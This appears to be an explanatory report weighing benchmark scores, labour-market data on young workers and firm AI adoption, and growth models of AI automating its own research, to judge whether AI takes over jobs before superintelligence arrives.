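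Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6 percent of comparisons, while GPT-5 reached 38.8 percent. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The company has since switched to an internal second version of the test. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists this version among the charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026 model. Scores on the new version would not be comparable with the old ones, and outsiders can't check an internal test.

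The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, product designs, animations, video games and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. The AI receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

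The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). GPT-5 passed 1.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75 percent. Developers have replaced all these models several times since, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they are still useful for working out why two tests of paid work gave such different results for the same model.

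| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Finished freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Report, spreadsheet, presentation | Design, animation, game, drawing |
| Requirement | As good as an expert's version | Acceptable to a client as the finished commission |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

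Length alone could explain a surprising amount. Suppose a 29-hour project consists of four parts, each as hard as a GDPval task, and a client rejects the whole project if any part is bad. If the parts succeed or fail independently, GPT-5 would complete

0.388^4 ≈ 2.3 percent

of such projects, close to its actual 1.7 percent. The match is partly luck, since half the projects took less than 11.5 hours and good work on one part makes good work on the next more likely.

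The products differ as well. A language model can write a report directly, but to make an animation it has to operate specialised programs and notice when something looks wrong on the screen. In GDPval, the AI also receives exact instructions and the right files. In an office, somebody has to find out what the client wants, ask for missing figures and revise the draft after a meeting. GDPval covers many more occupations than the Remote Labor Index, but it leaves out these parts of each job.

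An AI can therefore score high on GDPval and low on the Remote Labor Index, and neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could take over. A professional who produces a report in seven hours may spend the rest of her week attending meetings, making phone calls and deciding which report to write.

### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, thinks data from AI companies discredit the extrapolation. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes the assignments their own staff give it. He put the 80 percent horizon on those assignments at about nine minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI. METR has not tested the newest models this way, so he estimated their benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's general index of AI capability. He got roughly six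 hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as the horizons on staff assignments.

He also found that the difference was growing. From June to October, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicted. This growth in the difference matters more than its size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI improved as fast on real tasks as on benchmarks, it would reach any given horizon on real tasks 20 months later than on benchmarks with a doubling time of four months, or about three years later with a doubling time of seven months. If AI improves much more slowly on real tasks, the delay could last decades.

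Part of the 33-fold difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while staff at OpenAI already know theirs. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may need as little as a tenth of METR's time. At that extreme, a task METR counts as nine hours would take an OpenAI researcher 54 minutes, leaving a 3.3-fold difference from Naam's 16 minutes, or less than two doublings.

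The choice of tasks could bias the results in either direction. Researchers who see an agent improve may give it harder assignments of the same length, which would hide progress. They may also learn what it is good at and stop giving it other work, which would exaggerate progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the improvement. Some assignments are also vague or impossible, and the agent's tools sometimes break, so Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these problems.

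The required success rate matters most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates without human help for two ranges of task length. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Treating these ranges as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two points gives:

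| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The time horizon on OpenAI's real assignments grew almost as fast as METR's recent trend when measured at 50 percent success, but it hardly grew at 80 percent. Naam reports only the 80 percent figure, and his conclusion that growth is slow depends on it.

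The calculation is crude, especially for the 80 percent row, which extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. The curve became flatter between March and October because the agents improved more on the longer tasks. That would happen if many of the remaining failures had little to do with length, such as misunderstanding the request. If 15 percent of assignments were too vague for anyone to complete, an agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Its 80 percent horizon would therefore stay short even as it learned to do much longer tasks.

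Going from 16 minutes to a 2,000-hour work year takes about 13 doublings. The time horizon on real assignments would reach that length in early 2032 if each doubling took five months, but not until 2047 if each took 19 months. The data cover only a few months at one company, and they are compatible with both the early dates on Metaculus and the late ones from LEAP.

Naam's measure also leaves out work that AI does with some help. If an agent does most of a three-hour assignment and the researcher spends ten minutes correcting it, the agent has not completed the task on its own, but the researcher has saved nearly three hours. His figures are therefore more useful for judging when AI can replace a researcher than for judging how much work it already takes over. Corrections can take longer, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix, according to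 TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

METR had found much the same problem. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program tested it. In another METR study, software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests in the SWE-bench benchmark, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Naam is right that people misread the chart, but he goes too far in calling it wrong, since METR never presented it as a measure of ordinary work.

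METR's evidence gives less support to Todd's claim about AI's rate of improvement. As he notes, METR's original study rated its tasks for messiness and found that AI had improved at a similar rate on the messier ones. However, none of those tasks was as messy as new research, and the models in that study are now more than a year and a half old. OpenAI's data are newer and come from real work. They are good evidence that AI is well behind the benchmark trend on such work, but much weaker evidence that it is improving several times more slowly.

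### Job-level ability and general ability

Today's AI does not fit neatly with Gates's order of events, which suggests a machine good enough for ordinary jobs but well short of the best human minds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, where most professional mathematicians would fail. But in October its agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour assignments without help. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but unwise, able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted.

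Even within one company, AI's success varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, 69 percent of communication tasks and 58 percent of analysis tasks, but only 35 percent of assignments to launch training runs and 25 percent of those to write software for running finished models. AI can therefore become able to do some jobs years before others. The first will tend to be jobs like the invoice clerk's, with short, well-defined tasks and results that are easy to check. If "a lot of jobs" means a tenth or a fifth of all work, these tests support Gates's order, since AI could plausibly do that much while people are still better at a great deal of mental work.

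The tests support Gates's gap less if he meant most jobs. In the harder assignments, AI lacks judgment, an understanding of the situation and reliability over long projects. It needs the same abilities to match people across a broad range of mental work, so a system that could fill most office jobs would have largely acquired them. Such a system would be close to AGI, and its mathematics and programming might be far above the human level. For office work, the first part of Gates's gap, from machines that do jobs to human-level AI, would be short or nonexistent, although robots could still take much longer to learn manual jobs.

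These tests don't show that superintelligence would follow at once, because success in ordinary jobs is little evidence of how much further AI can improve. They also measure only what AI could do, so employment data are needed to tell whether companies have started using it to replace workers.

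## Labour-market evidence on how many jobs AI does

About a quarter of American firms now use AI, and few have cut staff because of it. The clearest sign of lost work is among people in their early twenties, whose employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused. Even if it caused all of it, the missing jobs in the best American data would amount to less than 1 percent of employment, so the job phase of Gates's sequence has barely begun.

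### What American firms report

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot to write its adverts or sort its tax records could truthfully answer no. The bureau then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share answering yes jumped.

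| Question | When | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| In producing goods or services | Start of 2024 | 4.6% |
| In producing goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| In any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| In any business function | Late September 2026 | 24.6% |

The first three figures come from EIG, an American think tank, and the last comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. On the new question, adoption rose by 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months. Joining the two series makes it look as if adoption more than doubled in a year.

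*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, describes another change. Since 19 October 2026 the bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", because an executive order requires the new name. The question still covers ordinary products such as customer-service agents and sales forecasts, so the answers won't measure how close superintelligence is.

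Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used a longer questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26. It found that only 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

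Most of this use is limited. In the same paper, 57 percent of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. AI had led to a fall in employment at 2 percent of firms. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to report such a fall, so that share may grow as firms use AI more.

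Other surveys suggest that firms save on labour mainly by leaving posts empty. *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that 26 percent of small and medium-sized firms using AI had skipped a hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off in response. They were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire as to have laid off a worker. This is consistent with the Census Bureau's 2 percent, because skipping a hire doesn't reduce a firm's current staff.

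Firms are less sure about AI's financial effect. In the PYMNTS survey, 44 percent called it positive and 27 percent had seen none so far. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 93 percent of the AI users among them reported a positive effect on the business, but only 18 percent had fully built AI into their core operations, and 84 percent said it had not changed their headcount. People who signed up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners. The Census Bureau's paper also links wider use of AI to better commercial performance, though firms that are doing well have more money to spend on AI.

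Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match between expected and actual use in the first half of 2025.

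New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds that a firm uses them grow by a constant factor each year. The odds measured by the Census Bureau's new question rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in 46 weeks, a factor of about 1.65 a year. If that continues, half of American firms will use AI around the end of 2028 and nine in ten will in 2033. But a firm counts as a user if one person drafts adverts with a chatbot, so adoption could reach 90 percent with very little automation of jobs.

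### Young workers in the Stanford payroll study

The most closely watched employment data come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far language models could do or speed up the tasks in each occupation. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group.

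They then compared people aged 22–25 in the two most exposed groups with people of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by 11 percent among the exposed young workers and rose by 10 percent among the rest. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19 percent

Older workers had no such gap. Among people aged 35–49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

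The first version of the study, in August 2025, gave a decline of 13 percent, but the economists calculated it differently. By the current measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and has grown by four points in a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, showed the decline still growing in October 2026, with weaker signs of the same pattern among workers up to 34.

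Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer young people while keeping the workers they already had. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

Anthropic publishes data on which occupations' tasks people bring to its Claude models, and on whether they hand the task over or work through it with the model. Using these data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but found no such decline where users mostly worked with the model. They consider this their most direct evidence about how AI might be causing the gap.

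A 19 percent shortfall sounds like a lot of jobs, but it applies to a small group. People aged 22–25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of the young workers in the study were in the two most exposed groups. Their employment is 21 points lower, measured against its 2022 level, than if it had grown like that of their peers:

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.9 percent

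If AI caused the entire gap, it would have removed just under 1% of jobs. This rough estimate leaves out work that AI does for people who keep their jobs, and any effect on the less exposed occupations used as the comparison. The true number is still probably lower, because AI is unlikely to have caused the entire gap.

### Rival explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and they tested several other possible causes. The table compares workers aged 22–25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth, using firms with records going back to 2018.

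| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The last figure is too imprecise to rule out zero.

Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap, though economists at Google blamed them when the study first appeared (Fortune, 2026). American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and more expensive credit discourages hiring. But the occupations that high rates hurt most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on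 office work.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation because many exposed jobs can be done from home, and a firm whose experienced staff are rarely in the office may find it harder to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job adverts, found that the link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall. The two teams had different data and defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role. Young people have also lost ground in the more exposed of the occupations that mostly have to be done on site, such as bank teller, filing clerk and bookkeeper, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation.

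Education makes the biggest difference, and taking it into account halves the gap. School closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case some of the gap has nothing to do with AI. Or AI may replace the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. No occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few cases that could distinguish the two explanations.

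The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, returning exposed occupations to their normal relative position by November 2022, and the remaining 17 took them below it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier part probably had causes other than AI. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, another Stanford institute, researchers have found similar declines in both Britain and the United States beginning in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year.

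The most serious doubt comes from national data. The ADP sample contains too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the estimated gap was 2.2 points, and the true gap could have been zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, the three economists attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the government survey. They also cite Tucker's study of government administrative records, which found patterns similar to theirs.

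AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations since about 2024. The 19 percent figure is best read as an upper limit on that effect for the exposed young workers in this sample, and national data suggest that the effect across the whole country is well below 19 percent.

### Danish firms that use chatbots and firms that do not

Danish data show which employers use AI, whereas the Stanford team knows only which occupations AI could affect. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

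They compared how workers' pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT arrived:

effect of chatbots = change among users − change among similar non-users

Subtracting the second change removes the effects of anything both groups experienced, such as inflation or a weak economy. The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

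The two economists found the same decline among young Danish workers in exposed occupations as the Stanford team had found in America. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced their hiring of young people any more than other workplaces had. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect hiring to fall more at the firms using it.

AI could still be responsible. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used them, so the comparison is between more use and less use. A firm might also stop recruiting before it introduces AI because it expects AI to do the work soon. And an accountancy firm that uses AI well may take clients from one that doesn't use it, in which case the jobs would be lost at the second firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise problems of this kind with all studies that compare adopters with non-adopters.

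The Danish study's biggest limitation is its timing. Its records stop in December 2024, when AI mostly meant chatbots that answered questions and the fully controlled American estimates had only just become significant. The study is strong evidence that the first two years of chatbots hardly changed pay or hours, but it does not cover the agents of 2026, which carry out whole assignments.

Danish workers reported considerable changes within their jobs. Where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, 28 percent of workers used them daily and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Of all users, 85 percent spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Around 17 percent of users in workplaces with such initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. If a clerk uses AI to finish the invoices by noon and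 spends the afternoon chasing late payers, the employer has automated some work without removing a job.

Humlum and Vestergaard also cite *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which found that many firms had adopted generative AI but few perceived much effect on employment or revenue per worker.

### Graduates and German managers

Other recent studies have found mixed results, and Rost and Stephany review several of them in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (26 November 2026). Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates. For Germany, Arntz and colleagues found that exposed workers aged 20–29 had done slightly worse, but not significantly so after accounting for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause. A study of job adverts in 110 economies found fewer vacancies in exposed occupations after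 ChatGPT's release, but the drop was no larger for junior posts than for senior ones.

Graduate unemployment has not risen, but this is compatible with the Stanford figures. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and takes a job in a shop is employed, and one who goes back to university is usually not counted as unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss in exposed ones, and total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. The unemployment data show that young Americans were still finding work of some kind, which is good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about whether particular entry-level jobs are disappearing.

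Rost and Stephany ran an experiment in the summer of 2026 with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. Half read that the work was standardised and clearly structured, and half read that it required judgment and knowledge of the context. Those told the work required judgment and context were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of an entry-level employee.

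The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced workers over the next two years, with the larger cut among beginners. The researchers had predicted an increase in experienced hiring. These are intentions, and firms often fail to carry out their plans. But about three quarters of those who answer this survey hold positions at or near the top of their firms, and two thirds of the respondents used AI at least several times a week. Their answers suggest that entry-level hiring will keep falling, most steeply for the sort of work that AI already does well in tests.

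### Why adoption takes years

AI could do more of today's work than firms have given it. Earlier technologies also went underused for a long time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, even if the models improve quickly, because people and organisations take time to put them to use. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method, such as a new way of training language models, from developing products that apply it, adopting those products, and changing organisations, laws and habits so that the benefits can spread. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but that shortens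 only some of the later work. An insurer that wants to settle claims with the model, for example, still has to learn how it fails on real claims, decide who answers for its mistakes and reorganise the department.

Their main historical case is the electric factory, taken from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Early factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around the flow of production and found or trained workers who could run them.

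Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the same process in Denmark. While employees learn new tools and rewrite procedures, they are building something useful that isn't counted as output, so measured productivity can stagnate or dip before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It would explain why so many firms use AI yet so few perceive much effect on employment or revenue per worker. But a technology that would never have much effect would produce the same early figures, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that large gains are coming.

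Gates and Alexander expect a shorter delay. Gates argues in his August essay that companies will have every incentive to let AI run alone once its work is free of errors. Alexander argues that retooling for AI will cost firms less than retooling for computers did. A firm that bought computers also needed an IT department, security experts and specialised software, and many firms put off the purchase because they did not want to hire the extra staff. An AI capable of most office jobs could do that work itself. It could start connecting itself to the firm's systems the day after the firm signed a contract, and train the staff to use it. He adds that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of computer makers at the same stage.

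The Danish survey partly supports each side. Workers needed no new machinery to start using chatbots, and 40 percent of them did so without any encouragement, whereas factory workers could not have adopted electric motors on their own. Yet only 7 percent of workers in workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use used them daily, and overall use was almost twice as high where employers had organised it. Alexander's argument also depends on an AI that can manage a messy project inside an unfamiliar company, which is where current systems are weakest. Until AI can do that, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about speed. After that, their examples from steam and electricity become a much poorer guide, except where the law causes the delay. Alexander regards regulation as the strongest reason to expect a long delay, though he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's driverless taxis by only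 about five years.

### If superintelligence arrives before firms catch up

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034. He then estimates the time from AGI to each of three further steps.

| Step after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
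| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could produce a century of technological progress in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He concludes that in most of his scenarios superhuman AI exists before ordinary AI has finished spreading. Comparing two medians does not quite prove that, but his figures allow a check. Suppose the two delays are independent and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. Curves that roughly fit his percentages have spreads of 1.8 for adoption and 1.7 for superhuman AI. The chance that superhuman AI comes first is then

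Φ( (ln 10 − ln 4) / √(1.8² + 1.7²) ) ≈ Φ(0.37) ≈ 64 percent

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. So by his estimates Gates's order fails in about two cases out of three, if "a lot of jobs" means half of office work. With the highest bar for superintelligence, the century of progress in a year, both medians are ten years and the order becomes a coin toss. The percentages are one well-informed writer's guesses, and he defers to other forecasters for much of his reasoning. They are useful because he estimated both delays from the same starting point, which most forecasters do not.

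Academic economists expect even slower adoption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports forecasts from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, which covered what AI could do but not how widely it would be used. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, including everything that freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers do.

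Even then, the economists expected 55 percent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62 percent now. About half of the fall would be due to AI, or roughly ten million jobs. That is

3.5 / 62 ≈ 6 percent

of today's workforce, twenty years after machines had overtaken people at most tasks. On this forecast, a superintelligence built at any time before 2050 would arrive in a country where most adults still had jobs or wanted them.

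The economists' forecast may be too cautious, because they reason from past technologies, none of which could do nearly everything a worker does. Their answers for the rapid case also varied widely. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. Metaculus users evidently expect a larger effect than the economists do, since they put American employment at about 40 percent only five years after AGI.

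The order Gates gave is therefore most likely to hold if the threshold is low, such as a tenth of all jobs, especially if firms automate standardised work first and stop replacing people who leave. If the threshold is half of all office jobs, the order depends on whether adoption takes three years or twenty. Adding up Alexander's median estimates gives AGI in 2034, superhuman AI in 2038 and half of knowledge work automated in 2044. On that schedule, a government that waited for mass unemployment before preparing for superintelligence would start about six years after it arrived.

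## Growth models of the step to superintelligence

Alexander's estimate of four years from AGI to superhuman AI is an informed guess, and so are the answers that AI Impacts' respondents gave about the same step. Growth models are attempts to calculate the step's length from the factors that would determine how quickly AI improved if AI systems did the research. Their results depend heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

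### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'." *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists "intelligence explosion" among the few terms in this field that later writers adopted.

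An intelligence explosion is not certain even if every machine can design a better one. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better still, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion requires improvements that stay the same size and come faster. Better machines do more research, which speeds progress up, but the easiest discoveries tend to come first, which slows it down.

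### The equation

Economists use a standard formula to weigh these two forces. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result. Then

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × R^a

where R is research effort, a describes how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a formula of this kind, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general.

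While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, R grows with S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(a−b)

where c is a constant that sets the initial pace. If a is larger than b, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If they are equal, S grows by a steady percentage each year. If a is smaller than b, software keeps improving, but at a falling rate.

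Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of one year, the formula gives:

| a − b | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

A small change in a or b can therefore make the difference between a takeoff of several years and one of two decades. When a exceeds b, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which for 0.2 is a little under eight years. No physical system can grow this way until the end of that time, so the formula can describe at most a limited period.

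Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, but not necessarily superintelligent. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. A thousandfold gain is almost seven such steps, so it would add roughly 45 points, nearly three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows whether a system 45 points above the first fully automated AI researcher would surpass the best people at nearly everything.

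### Estimates of the speed

Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, published an early formal model of takeoff in 2023. He called its framework compute-centric because it treats computing power as the main driver of what AI can do. In later papers, Forethought examines whether software improvements could cause an intelligence explosion without more chips. Software matters most in the short run because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

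In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past progress in algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They think *a* may well exceed *b* in the equation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then modelled the speed and size of such an explosion. Their result depends mainly on how much automation initially speeds up research, how much software improves with more research, and how far software is from its maximum efficiency.

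*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example using estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from historical data on three areas of AI research. In these estimates, the ratio a/b, which researchers call r, is between 1.2 and 1.9, above the critical value of 1. Chan and Winter's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate AI research.

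On average across the three areas, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so a − b is 0.39 and each doubling takes about three quarters as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The data are too limited to establish that a exceeds b. The 90 percent intervals for r run from 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of the three include values at which growth fades.

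The initial pace can matter as much as a − b. The table gives the time for ten doublings from three starting points. In the last column, automated researchers immediately make progress five times as fast as today. The factor of five is only an illustration.

| a − b | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 4.5 months | First doubling takes 27 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 3.9 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 months |
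| 0.2 | 5.8 years | 2.2 years | 5 months |
| 0 | 10 years | 3.8 years | 9 months |
| −0.2 | 20 years | 7.6 years | 1.5 years |

If software keeps its present pace when AI takes over the research, a thousandfold gain takes less than eight years even with a − b at −0.2. Diminishing returns of that size produce a gap of decades only if progress starts more slowly. The gap could also be long if software is already close to its limits. If it can become only a hundred times as efficient, for example, fewer than seven doublings remain, after which progress has to come from more chips or data.

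Chan and colleagues call the size of any speed-up uncertain, but they think it could be substantial because automation would add so many researchers. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing gives

10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 20 million researcher-days per day

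with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that OpenAI would stop using its computers for anything else. Even a hundredth of the lower figure would be 20,000 researchers, several times the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. How much 20,000 extra researchers would achieve is another matter, because they could duplicate each other's work or all be waiting for the same experiment.

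Historical estimates of r may be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements to models after their initial training, which would make the estimates too low. The equation also assumes that software twice as good is worth twice as many researchers, but an improvement in ability might be worth far more than that, because a thousand mediocre mathematicians can't always replace one brilliant one.

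### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. By "self-sustaining acceleration" they mean that AI progress would speed up even if companies added no more people or chips. Their condition is

r × g × 6.5 > 1

where g is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 converts better algorithms into index points. To estimate r, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The condition then requires g to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

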